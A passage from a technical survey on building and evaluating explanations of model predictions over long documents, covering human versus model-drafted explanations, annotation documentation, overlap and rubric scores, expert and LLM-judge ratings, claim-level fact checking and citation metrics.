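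It may cost less to have a model draft each explanation and a person correct it. Wiegreffe and Marasović recommended a version of this in 2021, in which people edit explanations that were written by others or generated automatically. They cited a study that found fewer telltale patterns in a dataset when people edited sentences instead of writing them from scratch. Drafts are much more fluent now, which makes them more useful but also makes their mistakes harder to notice.

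Model-written explanations can be useful. Dhaini, Vladika and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM-Generated Textual Explanations Enhance Model Classification Performance?*, added explanations to the input of four small classifiers. On health claims, model explanations improved accuracy more than medical experts' explanations did. On e-SNLI, the best model-written set raised average accuracy by 19 percentage points over no explanation but stayed about 10 points below the human set. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *A Rose by Any Other Name*, found that model explanations were about as good as human ones for estimating how people's labels would vary, as long as people supplied some labels. Both experiments used short texts, and neither shows that a model's explanation of a long document is correct.

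The larger problem is that drafts can sway the people who correct them. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, ran a preregistered experiment with 410 crowdworkers who assigned themes to excerpts from community conversations. The majority's labels had a 40% overlap with GPT-4's when workers had no help, and an overlap of between 81% and 87% when they saw GPT-4's suggestions. The suggestions didn't save time either, though workers who saw them had to answer an extra question about the quality of the suggestions.

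Showing annotators GPT-4's suggestions can greatly affect evaluation. GPT-4's F1 was 0.47 against the unassisted labels but 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions, although its answers were the same. Agreement among the workers also rose, which a dataset builder could easily mistake for better quality. The labels became less varied as they moved toward GPT-4's view. The number of excerpts labeled with one theme, basing decisions on data, rose from 4 to 19 out of 200.

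The experiment tested crowdworkers on subjective labels, so experts who write explanations may resist suggestions better. But studies of written drafts point the same way:

- Do, Mirani and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?*, had 30 novices write and edit descriptions of videos for blind viewers. Good drafts saved time, but the existing wording influenced the edits, and some subtle errors survived.
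- *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) reports that people who could edit a paragraph about their own opinion changed it so rarely and so little that the researchers had to alter their planned analysis.
- In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), authors edited a scientific abstract less when they found it more readable.

Arguments written by models can also change what people believe. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) asked people to rate answers to common-sense questions on a five-point scale. An argument against a correct answer lowered its average rating by more than a point, and an argument for a wrong answer raised its rating by almost half a point. The questions were about everyday life, so readers could rely on their own experience. An annotator who has just read a persuasive draft about a 5,000-word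 report has less knowledge of their own to check it against.

Drafts also save only a small part of the cost, because the annotator still has to read the document. If drafts halved the 40 minutes of marking and writing in the budget above, they would save $10,000, or 14% of the total. That saving is too small to justify the risk that the reference explanations will favor the model that drafted them.

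It is better for annotators to write their explanations before they see a model's suggestions. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), annotators saw a model's labels only after making their initial judgments. The human labels were usually correct but incomplete, with precision above 0.9 for eight of nine labels but recall often around 0.5. The model found some examples that people had overlooked. For long documents, a model could list further passages for and against the label once the annotator has finished, and the annotator could add those that matter.

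He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, give another reason to start with people. They wanted to improve the written guidelines that models use to label tutoring transcripts. The models reached 64.9% accuracy when experts labeled difficult cases and gave their own reasons, compared with 57.8% when experts edited guidelines that a model had revised. Their task was different, but the result suggests that experts contribute more when they write their own reasons than when they correct a model's text.

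Model-written drafts are still reasonable for training data, where an occasional error does less harm. Dataset builders who use them should have people explain at least a tenth of the documents without seeing any model output, so that others can measure how the drafts influence the explanations. The model that writes the drafts should not be one that the dataset will later be used to test.

### Document how people made the explanations

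Many papers omit annotation details that later users need. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia et al., 2026) examined 2,667 annotation tasks from papers published between 2018 and 2025. For 90.4% of the tasks, the papers stated how annotators were recruited, but they described annotator training for only 18.7% and released the guidelines for 34.1%. These figures are approximate because a language model extracted the information, and its agreement with human labels was moderate, about the same as agreement between people.

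The documentation should cover who the annotators were, what they knew about the field, how much training and pay they received, and how many people explained each document. It should also state whether annotators saw the label or any model output before they wrote their explanations. If a model helped, Kunilovskaya and colleagues recommend recording its exact version, the prompts, the settings and how much of the document it received.

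The published files for a dataset of long documents should include the time annotators spent on each document and every explanation as it stood before adjudication. Wiegreffe and Marasović point out that the rejected or unedited versions can serve as examples of bad explanations.

### Signs of a bad dataset

Repetition is the easiest sign of a poor explanation to find. In CoS-E, the incorrect explanation "rivers flow trough valleys" [sic] appears for 529 different questions, probably because one worker pasted it. But repeated patterns are not always a fault. Many e-SNLI explanations still followed 28 templates after uninformative explanations had been filtered out, partly because there are only so many ways to explain why one sentence follows from another. The useful test is whether an explanation contains something specific about its document.

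| Sign | How to detect it |
|---|---|
| Annotators copied or recycled text | Search for repeated sentences, replace names and numbers with blanks, and search again. Group the results by annotator. |
| Explanations are too general | Give a reader one explanation and five documents with the same label. The reader should be able to pick the right document. |
| Annotators didn't read to the end | Look for times that are too short for the document's length, and plot where the cited passages lie. If most are near the beginning, read some of the later pages for missed evidence. |
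| Links don't support the statements | Open at least 50 random links, and have a reader judge each statement from the linked passage alone. |
| Explanations are one-sided | Have someone search 30 documents only for evidence against the label, then count how often the explanations mention what they find. |
| Labels don't depend on the document | Ask several models for the label without the document, and compare their accuracy with always choosing the most common label. |
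| A few writers' habits dominate | Train a classifier to identify the annotator from the explanation. If it succeeds, put some annotators' work only in the test set. |
| People barely corrected the model's drafts | Compare drafts with final versions, and insert a few deliberate errors to see how many the editors catch. |
| Agreement is high because everyone saw the same suggestions | Compare it with agreement among annotators who saw none. |

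## Scoring an explanation against references and expert judgment

A program can compare a model's explanation with a human-written reference in seconds, but the simplest scores only count shared words. Experts who read the explanations provide better evidence but cost much more. Both methods measure an explanation's content and plausibility, not its faithfulness.

### Word overlap and embedding scores

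ROUGE is a family of scores designed for summaries. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the two basic forms:

- ROUGE-N = the number of N-word sequences in the reference that also occur in the model's text, divided by the number of N-word sequences in the reference
- ROUGE-L = the length of the longest series of words that occurs in the same order in both texts, divided by the number of words in the reference

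Suppose the reference for the invented derailment case is "The company was at fault because it missed the April inspection." One model generates "The company was not at fault because it made the April inspection." Another generates "The contractor is to blame, since nobody checked the track in April."

| Explanation | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong ("not at fault") | 10/11 = 0.91 | 7/10 = 0.70 | 10/11 = 0.91 |
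| Right ("to blame") | 3/11 = 0.27 | 0/10 = 0 | 3/11 = 0.27 |

The wrong explanation differs from the reference by only one added word and one replaced word, but these changes reverse both the verdict and the fact behind it. The right explanation shares only "the" (twice) and "April" with the reference.

Embedding scores are meant to solve the second problem. BERTScore represents each token as an embedding, a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding words. It pairs each token of the reference with the most similar token in the model's text and averages the similarities, so "blame" can partly match "fault". In one test on shortened texts, *BERTScore* (2019) reports a correlation of 0.64 between the recall version of the score and human ratings of preserved meaning, compared with 0.51 for ROUGE-L. But a "not" still affects only a token or two. On legal sentences, *JUDGEBERT* (2025) found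 that BERTScore was higher than the human rating in 82% of cases, which makes it too lenient for law, where one word can reverse a ruling.

ROUGE-1 is less sensitive to a single changed word when explanations are long. Replacing one word lowers the score by 9 percentage points with an 11-word reference, but by only 0.2 points with a 500-word reference. Long explanations of the same judgment also share names, dates and legal phrases, which raises their scores even when they reach different conclusions.

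Longer documents usually allow more valid explanations. If a judgment contains five grounds and any two of them justify the outcome, there are ten valid pairs. If the reference gives one of these pairs, a model that picks a pair at random will match it one time in ten and share neither ground with it three times in ten. *e-ViL* (2021) found signs of this effect in explanations of answers about images. Across 3,566 rated explanations, the best automatic score had a correlation of only 0.293 with human ratings. In the dataset whose questions allowed the most varied explanations, ROUGE had no significant correlation with human ratings.

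Overlap scores such as ROUGE can still detect a broken system, but they are not a reasonable way to rank two working ones. *Accountable and Explainable Methods for Complex Reasoning over Text* (2022) used ROUGE only to check that generated fact-check explanations kept the important information and stayed on topic.

### Scoring by parts

If the reference consists of separate reasons, an evaluator can check each one. Wang and colleagues do this for the diagnoses in *DiReCT*, where each reason links an observation in the note to a diagnosis. Let O be the set of physicians' observations, Ô the set of the model's observations, and |O| and |Ô| the number of observations in each. Let m be the number of observations in both sets for which the model also gives a matching reason and diagnosis.

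Suppose the physicians list 8 observations and the model lists 10, with 6 appearing in both lists. Together, the lists contain 12 different observations. For 4 of the 6 shared observations, the reason and diagnosis also match.

- Precision = |O ∩ Ô| / |Ô| = 6/10 = 0.60
- Recall = |O ∩ Ô| / |O| = 6/8 = 0.75
- Overlap = |O ∩ Ô| / |O ∪ Ô| = 6/12 = 0.50
- Explanation score for shared observations = m / |O ∩ Ô| = 4/6 = 0.67
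- Explanation score for all observations = m / |O ∪ Ô| = 4/12 = 0.33

The scores need to be read together. If the model adds ten irrelevant observations, its recall stays at 0.75 and its first explanation score at 0.67, but its precision falls to 0.30 and its second explanation score to 0.18. A model that gives a single observation with the right reason has perfect precision and a perfect first explanation score, but its second explanation score is only 1/8.

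Two models with equally accurate labels can differ greatly on these measures. When Wang and colleagues gave models the diagnostic paths, Llama 3 70B and GPT-4 Turbo both reached the right diagnosis in 61% of notes. Llama found more of the physicians' observations (54% compared with 48%), but it also listed more observations that the physicians hadn't, so its precision was lower (0.31 compared with 0.49). Its explanation score for all observations was 0.12, and GPT-4 Turbo's was 0.21.

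Wang and colleagues used a small language model, Llama 3 8B, to decide which observations and reasons match, and had three physicians check 100 samples. The paper reports average agreement of 0.89 for observations and 0.84 for reasons, but the published confidence intervals lie entirely below those averages, so either the averages or the intervals must be wrong. In the example above, a single matching error would change the last score from 4/12 to 3/12 or 5/12.

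These formulas also give every observation the same weight. For a patient with a hemorrhagic stroke, missing the pool of blood in the brain lowers an explanation's score no more than missing a headache.

### Rubrics

A rubric lists what a good answer to one task must contain, and can give the important points more weight. *Post-Training Agents for Long-Document Reasoning* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026) used rubrics for questions about professional documents with a median length of 27 pages. Experts wrote about 11 criteria per task, with a maximum of 30. Each criterion is a single statement that a grader can mark as met or not met. The tasks ask for answers rather than explanations of predictions, but the method can also be used to score explanations.

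Most criteria describe something the user would expect, and they have a weight of 1.0, 0.6 or 0.3, depending on how serious their absence would be. The others, called "dodged bullets", describe a likely mistake that the answer should avoid. When an answer makes such a mistake, it loses 0.6. The score is

r = max(0, weights of expected criteria met − penalties) / total weight of expected criteria

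A rubric for the derailment case might expect four things:

- the missed inspection in April (1.0)
- the contract's monthly requirement (1.0)
- why the flood in May doesn't excuse April (0.6)
- how slowly cracks grow (0.3)

The total is 2.9. The rubric also has a penalty for claiming that the company missed its March inspection, which it carried out.

An explanation that omits the flood scores 2.3/2.9, or 0.79. One that covers everything but invents the missed March inspection also scores (2.9 − 0.6)/2.9, or 0.79. An explanation that covers everything and adds three pages of irrelevant detail scores 1.0, as does one with an invented fact that the expert didn't anticipate. Such a rubric therefore lowers the score for every listed omission, but for additions only if the expert anticipated them. The overlap formula in *DiReCT* instead lowers the score for anything extra, including valid evidence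 that the physicians missed. An evaluator who uses a rubric should limit or report the length of explanations, and check unlisted statements against the document separately.

When several explanations are valid, a rubric criterion can accept any of them, for example "names at least one of these three grounds". This is the main advantage of a rubric over a single reference text, but an expert has to find the alternatives first.

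The average share of criteria met can be high even when few answers are completely right. Mehta and colleagues report that GPT-5.6 Sol met 83% of the criteria on average but met all of them in only 31% of 100 test tasks. The stricter measure is also less stable. Four runs of one of their trained models passed 23%, 24%, 24% and 27% of the tasks.

### Ratings by experts

Two sets of ratings on Indian court cases show that automatic scores can differ greatly from expert opinion. For PredEx, the large set of Indian judgments, Nigam and colleagues asked experts to rate generated explanations of 50 cases from 1 (entirely incorrect or irrelevant) to 5 (completely accurate and possibly better than the expert's explanation).

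| Model | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | Expert rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.63 | 2.24 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.62 | 3.06 |
| Llama 2 7B, tuned on PredEx | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.69 | 2.84 |

Tuning raised ROUGE-1 by more than half, but the expert rating fell slightly. This is probably because the reference explanations are passages copied from judgments, so the tuned model learned to use similar wording. It also sometimes repeated itself or stopped in the middle of an explanation.

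The fall of 0.22 could be chance, because the published counts of each rating imply standard deviations of 0.93 and 1.00, which give the difference a margin of error of about 0.38. Still, a very large gain in overlap brought no detectable gain in rated quality. Nigam and colleagues also had explanations of 54 ILDC cases rated, but those ratings are inconclusive because one table gives the tuned model the higher average (3.65 compared with 3.30) and another gives it the lower one.

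For the appeal-prediction system *Vichara*, three advocates with seven to eight years of experience rated 25 explanations from each of four models. They read the case document and the predicted outcome, and rated each explanation from 1 to 5 for clarity, linking (how well it connects the facts to the outcome) and usefulness to a lawyer. Their agreement was fairly high, with kappas of 0.66, 0.70 and 0.63.

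| Model | Clarity | Linking | Usefulness | ROUGE-1 on PredEx | BERTScore on PredEx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 4.57 | 4.96 | 4.37 | 38.6 | 82.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.11 | 4.44 | 3.85 | 35.8 | 82.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.43 | 3.77 | 3.29 | 32.1 | 81.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3.44 | 3.29 | 3.33 | 38.7 | 81.7 |

Qwen2.5 has the highest ROUGE-1 score but the lowest rating for linking. BERTScore separates the two models that the lawyers preferred from the other two, but all four scores are within 1.4 points out of 100, so few readers would think the difference mattered.

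Separate questions are more informative than the single scale used for PredEx, but these three leave gaps. An explanation can earn a 5 for linking by making a strong case for a wrong prediction. None of the questions covers whether the explanation omits evidence against the prediction. GPT-4o mini's linking score of 4.96 is also so close to the maximum that a better model could not score noticeably higher.

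### Language models as judges

Expert ratings are expensive. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (Namazov, Koref and Habernal, 2026) reports a study of ten human-rights cases that cost thousands of euros. Many evaluators therefore use a language model to do the rating.

Evidence on how well such judges agree with legal experts is mixed. Namazov and colleagues gave an expert three sets of highlights from each of the ten cases and asked whether each set was sufficient to establish a violation. The best of three open models agreed with the expert at a kappa of 0.40, but with only 30 items, the 95% interval ran from 0.05 to 0.71, or from almost no agreement to good agreement. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) found that a model's grades for written judgments in a Polish qualifying exam differed substantially from the examiners' grades. One examiner said of the AI-written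 judgments, "it looks legitimate until you read it carefully". By contrast, *Multi-Source Retrieval and Reasoning for Legal Sentencing Prediction* (2026) reports that on 200 Chinese cases, the best model's ratings of extracted sentencing factors correlated with three experts' ratings almost as well as the experts' ratings did with one another. Checking a list of factors is easier than grading a whole argument, which may explain much of the difference.

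The wording of the question can matter more than the choice of judge. Arunkumar V (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, studied explanations of denied requests. In one case, a family applying for public housing has too many assets and also owns a suitable home, and either fact alone rules them out. A model's explanation mentions only the assets. The explanation is true, but the family will be refused again if it reduces its assets and reapplies.

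Because the decisions follow exact rules, Arunkumar V could compute which explanations would help an applicant. Three judge models then rated 2,800 explanations each. Asked whether the reasons were correct, they gave 84–89% of the explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5, and their ratings barely separated helpful explanations from unhelpful ones, with an AUROC of 0.56 to 0.62. AUROC is the probability that a judge rates a random helpful explanation above a random unhelpful one, so guessing would score 0.5. Asked whether acting on the explanation would work, GPT-6 Luna reached 0.97 and Gemma 4 31B reached 0.92, but Qwen3.8 27B reached only 0.67.

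Question order also affected GPT-6 Luna's rating of overall quality, which had an AUROC of 0.94 when it came right after the question about outcomes and 0.89 when it was the only question. The experiment suggests asking about specific failures, one question per call, instead of asking whether an explanation is good. Its rules were short, so it doesn't show that the same judges could find an omitted ground in a 50-page judgment.

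LLM judges also tend to prefer longer texts. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), the longer of two summaries won about 74% of the comparisons, although the average difference was only 13–14 words. Longer summaries may contain more information, so this alone doesn't prove bias. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), GPT-4o disagreed with the human choice in 419 cases and picked the longer answer in 248 of them. *Judging the Judges* (2026) separated length from quality by adding filler to some answers and cutting others short. Three judges preferred the padded answers on balance, while a Claude model slightly preferred the originals. All of them usually noticed when an answer was incomplete. An evaluator can run the same test by padding 50 explanations with empty sentences and counting how often the judge prefers the padded versions.

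A judge that has to read the source document faces further problems. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) tested what a judge needs in order to find errors in a text:

- With only a reference answer, the judge did no better than with no extra material. Access to the text's own source raised the share of errors it found by 32 percentage points.
- A plausible but wrong document of the same length raised false alarms from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer.
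- Hiding the right source among ten irrelevant documents cost 2 to 5 points of recall, while the most relevant 11% of the source preserved 98% of it.
- Where the text paraphrased its source, as summaries do, the judge was barely better than guessing (a balanced accuracy of 0.52, where 0.5 is chance).

The last result is the most worrying for explanations of long documents, since they consist largely of paraphrase.

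LLM judges differ in how much input length affects their accuracy. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), GPT-5.6 chose the better of two responses about 81% of the time at every input length up to 64,000 tokens. A judge with 4 billion parameters fell from 78% at 4,000 tokens to 44% at 64,000, though there were only nine items at that length. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) found that the effect of the length of the text being judged depended on the dataset, and that longer wasn't always worse.

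A judge using a checklist can skip much of the reading if it has a good reference. *Gavel* (2026) evaluates summaries of lawsuits whose files can be as long as several novels. The models it used extracted checklist items less accurately from the case files than from expert summaries. This supports paying experts to write the rubric once, so that the judge only has to compare each explanation with it.

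### Whether explanations help people decide

A lawyer may rate an explanation as useful without making better decisions with it. Hashemi Chaleshtori, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP*, tested this on claims about confidentiality agreements. Participants with training in law or administration had seven minutes to decide whether an agreement supported a claim, contradicted it or didn't mention it. They could reveal a model's prediction and its confidence before giving a first answer. Some then saw highlighted words or the training examples that had most influenced the model, and answered again. The researchers collected 1,108 answers.

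Neither kind of explanation reliably helped. In every condition, people working with the model scored at least 9.5 F1 points lower than the model alone. When the model was wrong, people were right 26.9% of the time without explanations and 14.8% with highlights. Those percentages are consistent with counts of 7 out of 26 and 4 out of 27, so the drop may be due to chance. Still, there is no sign that highlights helped people catch the model's mistakes.

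Asking twice is worth copying because it shows what the explanation changed. An evaluator can report how often people correct a wrong first answer when the model is right, and how often they keep a correct first answer when the model is wrong. An explanation that merely persuades will raise the first figure and lower the second.

The study also found a problem with the labels. In a follow-up on claims the model had got wrong, a researcher reviewed 29 answers and changed the official label for 11 of them, which raised the participants' F1 on those 29 from 34.9% to 79.4%. Evaluators should therefore check the labels of the hardest documents before concluding that the people or the explanations failed.

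Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues did not test written explanations, and their model is now old. Long written explanations might help more than highlights because they can give reasons why a clause matters. They might also do more harm, since the arguments Palta and colleagues showed readers made wrong answers seem more plausible. Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues reviewed 53 explanation datasets and recommend only four for studies like theirs, including ILDC. They rejected PUBHEALTH because its input is a finished fact-check.

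### Which scores to use, and on how many documents

For most comparisons of long explanations, the following set is enough:

1. **Content.** Use precision, recall and the explanation score for all observations if the dataset marks complete evidence. If several explanations are valid, use a weighted rubric and report the explanations' length next to the score.
2. **Expert ratings.** Have at least two experts rate the same documents for every system without knowing which system wrote what. Ask separately whether the explanation justifies the outcome and whether it omits anything that could change it.
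3. **A judge model for the remaining documents.** Have it mark one criterion per call, and compare it with the experts on about 200 items first. At that size, the interval around a kappa like the one for the human-rights cases would shrink to roughly ±0.13. If it compares pairs, run both orders.
4. **A decision study,** if the explanations are supposed to help people decide.

ROUGE and BERTScore can stay in an appendix as a check for broken output.

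The number of documents needed depends on the smallest difference that matters. The table gives the number needed for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, assuming ratings have a standard deviation of about 1 point, as they did on PredEx. The last column also assumes that the two systems' ratings on the same document have a correlation of 0.5, which should be checked in a pilot.

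| Difference in average rating | Different documents for each system | Same documents for both |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 16 per system | 8 |
| 0.5 points | 63 per system | 32 |
| 0.25 points | 252 per system | 126 |

A study with 25 documents, the number per model in *Vichara*, can detect a difference of about 0.6 points if both systems explain the same documents, or 0.8 if they don't. Comparing pass rates takes more documents. To distinguish a 60% pass rate from a 70% one, an evaluator needs about 356 documents per system if the systems explain different documents.

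## Checking the explanation's statements against the document

An explanation can resemble the reference explanation and still be wrong about the document. To check for this, an evaluator splits the explanation into single statements, finds the passages relevant to each one, and decides whether they support it, contradict it or don't mention it. This check doesn't require a reference explanation, and it can catch wrong justifications like those readers found in answers about NoCha's novels.

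*VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) applied the whole procedure to summaries of 100 patients' hospital stays. A language model split each summary into statements and each patient's notes into facts. A search selected up to 50 facts for each statement, and the model then labeled the statement "supported", "not supported" or "not addressed". One summary listed worsening septic shock as the reason for a patient's breathing tube. The model labeled this "not supported" because the nursing notes listed a procedure as the reason.

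Three clinicians also labeled each of the 13,290 statements. This took 1,618 hours, or about 2.4 minutes per judgment. At that speed, one person would need over an hour to check an explanation with 30 statements.

### Splitting the explanation

A sentence often contains several claims, and the document may support only some of them. For model-written summaries, the clinicians agreed on 88.5% of single claims and 84.7% of whole sentences, but splitting the sentences into claims produced about 2.2 times as many items to check.

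Splitting can also damage the statements:

- **Pronouns lose their referents.** Taken alone, "It was closed throughout May" could be about a railway line or a depot. The checker in *RH-RAG* (2026) resolves such references before it judges a claim. In a long explanation, the name may be several paragraphs back, so the splitter needs the full text.
- **Lists produce nonsense.** One summary listed several tests, including an ultrasound of the heart, and then several conditions that they had ruled out. The model extracted the claim that the heart ultrasound showed no infection around the eyes.
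- **Reasons disappear.** The sentence about the breathing tube could become "the patient had a breathing tube" and "the patient had septic shock". The notes may support both, although the stated reason is wrong. An explanation consists largely of such links, so each "because" should stay in a statement of its own.

### Finding the passages

If the search misses the relevant passage, the checker may reject a true statement. Chung and colleagues found that retrieving more facts often changed the label, usually toward the clinicians' answer, and accuracy was still rising at 50 facts. *HalluHard* (2026) warns that search snippets can miss evidence in tables, footnotes and later sections.

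Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, tested six automatic checkers on stories, human-rights judgments and scientific papers. For each statement s, the method finds the K most similar sentences in the document and adds w neighboring sentences on either side of each, which gives passages d₁ to d_K. If M is the checker's score, then

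score(s) = the highest of M(s, d₁), …, M(s, d_K)

On the judgments, widening each passage from one sentence to five raised one checker's average score from 0.36 to 0.64. There were no human labels to show whether the higher scores were more accurate, but a score is clearly hard to interpret without knowing the passage length.

Taking the highest score also fails when the evidence is split between two passages. In the derailment case, the contract's annex requires monthly inspections and the log shows none in April. Neither passage alone proves that the company missed an inspection, so the checker should receive them together. Taking the highest score can also mean missing a passage elsewhere that contradicts the statement.

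Some statements summarize evidence from many chapters. On the stories and judgments, Mujahid and colleagues found that the checkers generally gave lower scores to broad statements that resembled much of the document. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) tries to handle both broad and narrow statements by dividing the document into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 pieces and checking at every scale. But a sixteenth of an average NoCha novel is still about 6,200 words, so books need finer divisions too.

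To verify that a document never mentions something, a checker has to examine every passage, because a search cannot confirm an absence. Suppose the statement is that a 200-passage report records no inspection in April. If the checker wrongly reports an inspection in 1% of passages, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87%. A person should therefore read the flagged passages before rejecting the statement. Missing a real inspection is the more serious error, because a single one makes the statement false.

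### Deciding whether a passage supports the statement

Checkers and people both have trouble distinguishing the ways a statement can lack support. Agreement was only 34% on claims from model-written summaries that at least one clinician labeled "not supported". The figure is low partly because it excludes claims that no clinician labeled this way. The label also combined contradictions with partial support. Four labels are clearer: supported, partly supported, contradicted and not mentioned. An evaluator can still merge the last two in the overall score if experts can't reliably tell them apart.

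The passage must also be about the same subject as the statement. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) instructs the checker to treat a passage as irrelevant if it merely shares a name with the subject of the claim. In a hospital record, a heart attack listed under family history may be the father's rather than the patient's.

Wording can affect a checker's result even when the meaning stays the same. Mujahid and colleagues had a model rewrite summaries with logically equivalent negations, such as "did not carry out" for "missed". One checker, UniEval, handled the rewritten summaries badly in all three fields.

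Another approach is to turn each statement into a question. In *LongSumEval* (2026), a model answers each question using only the document, or returns "UNANSWERABLE", and a program compares its answers with the summary's. A fluent statement might sway the checker, whereas a question such as "When was the last inspection before the derailment?" doesn't suggest an answer. The method still depends on asking about the right details.

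### Inferences, legal rules and medical knowledge

A good explanation often needs information that the document doesn't contain. For the invented heart-failure note, this was the rule that an ejection fraction below 40% indicates reduced function. A strict checker would mark the rule as unsupported, so a model could raise its score by leaving it out, even though readers need it to understand the explanation.

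Other annotation schemes allow for this. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) separates the document from outside knowledge and has a class for sentences with no fact to verify. The guidelines for book summaries in *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025) accept reasonable inferences and clearly implied information.

For explanations, each type of statement needs its own test:

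| Type | Example | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Fact about the case | The patient's ejection fraction is 32%. | The document |
| Inference | The patient's heart function is reduced. | Whether it follows from the stated facts and rules |
| Legal rule | Rioting requires at least five people. | The statute in force at the time |
| Medical knowledge | A value below 40% indicates reduced function. | A clinical guideline |

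A general statement such as "heart attacks can weaken the heart" may come from a textbook, but a claim about the patient, such as "this patient had a heart attack", must be stated in the record or follow from it. Otherwise, a model could present an invented fact as general knowledge.

Even a specific fact may be true but missing from the document. In the study by Chung and colleagues, the doctors who wrote the original summaries had also talked to patients and read notes that are not in the dataset. An evaluator should report such statements as "not mentioned" rather than false.

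### Citation recall and citation precision

If the explanation cites passages, an evaluator can also check whether those passages are sufficient and relevant. The standard measures come from ALCE, a benchmark by Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*:

- Citation recall = the share of statements that their cited passages, taken together, fully support
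- Citation precision = the share of citations that are correct

In ALCE, a citation is irrelevant if its passage alone doesn't support the statement but the other cited passages do. A citation is correct if it is not irrelevant and the statement has full support. LongBench-Cite, a later benchmark for long documents, is more lenient. It gives half a point of recall for partial support and a full point to uncited introductions, transitions and conclusions drawn from earlier statements. It also accepts any citation that supports part of the statement.

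The table shows scores for an invented explanation of the derailment that contains ten statements and ten citations. Each pair of figures gives the ALCE score first and the LongBench-Cite score second.

| Statement | What the cited passages show | Recall | Correct citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The company had to inspect the track. | The contract supports it. | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
| 2. The contract required monthly inspections. | The annex supports it. | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
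| 3. The log has no inspection from March 4 to June 5. | The log supports it. | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
| 4. The company missed April and May. | The annex and the log support it only together. | 1 / 1 | 2 / 2 |
| 5. Flooding closed the line throughout May. | The company's statement supports it. A map adds nothing. | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
| 6. The train derailed on June 5. | The police report supports it. | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
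| 7. The company made every inspection the year before. | The cited pages cover only January to June. | 0 / 0.5 | 0 / 1 |
| 8. The crack was in the left rail. | The cited page puts it in the right rail. | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| 9. Such cracks usually grow for months. | No citation | 0 / 0 | None |
| 10. The company was therefore at fault. | No citation | 0 / 1 | None |
| Total | | 6 / 7.5 | 7 / 8 |

ALCE's recall is 6/10 = 0.60 and its precision is 7/10 = 0.70. LongBench-Cite's recall is 0.75 and its precision is 0.80. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 0.65 under ALCE and 0.77 under LongBench-Cite. *CiteEval* (2025) recommends also calculating scores for only the statements with citations, which would raise ALCE's recall to 6/8 = 0.75.

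If the rest of the log confirms the inspections from July to December, only statement 8 misreports the document. A recall of 0.60 therefore doesn't mean that 40% of the explanation is wrong. Evaluators should report document support and citation quality separately.

### Citing while answering or afterwards

A model can cite passages as it answers, or a system can search for evidence after the answer is complete. *Attribute or Abstain*, by Buchmann and colleagues, compares the two. The scores below combine agreement with human-marked evidence on some tasks and the share of supported statements on others. The last two columns give the share of supported statements in summaries of government reports.

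| Model | All six tasks, citing while answering | All six tasks, evidence found afterwards | Summaries, citing while answering | Summaries, evidence found afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-XL, fine-tuned | 68.3 | 57.2 | 71 | 90 |
| GPT-4 | 60.3 | 47.2 | 62 | 63 |
| GPT-3.5 | 52.3 | 48.3 | 59 | 74 |
| Mistral 7B | 26.3 | 46.2 | 0 | 63 |
| Longchat 7B | 10.5 | 40.5 | 9 | 67 |

On average, the large and fine-tuned models did better when they cited evidence while answering than when they looked for it afterwards, and doing so had almost no effect on the quality of their answers. But only summarization resembles writing a long explanation. The summaries average 517 words, while answers in the other five tasks average at most 12. On the summaries, finding evidence afterwards worked as well or better for every model. This may be partly because summaries repeat the document's wording,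 which makes the evidence easy to find. Finding evidence afterwards would probably help less with explanations that involve more inference.

Buchmann and colleagues ranked answers by how well the evidence supported them. The top-ranked answers were better on questions about a single fact, such as one obligation in a contract, but hardly better on questions about scientific papers, where answers often combine several facts. Of the 50 answers with the lowest support scores on the scientific-paper questions, 46 had insufficient evidence, but many were correct, so discarding explanations with weak citations would discard some that are right.

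*LongCite* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) introduced LongBench-Cite, which has 1,000 questions in English and Chinese. Models cite numbered sentences or short ranges of sentences, so readers don't have to search a whole page. The researchers also created 44,600 training examples using a language model, which answered each question first, then found relevant chunks of the document and picked out the supporting sentences. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on these examples reached a citation F1 of 72.0, with citations averaging 85 tokens, compared with 65.6 and 220 tokens for GPT-4o.

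These scores are now mainly of historical interest, but the trade-off between citing while answering and adding citations afterwards is still worth testing. When Zhang and colleagues had the model GLM-4 cite sentences while answering, its citation F1 was 65.4, but its answers scored 95% as high as they did without citations. Their method of adding citations in stages after the answer was written reached a citation F1 of 65.8 and left the answers unchanged.

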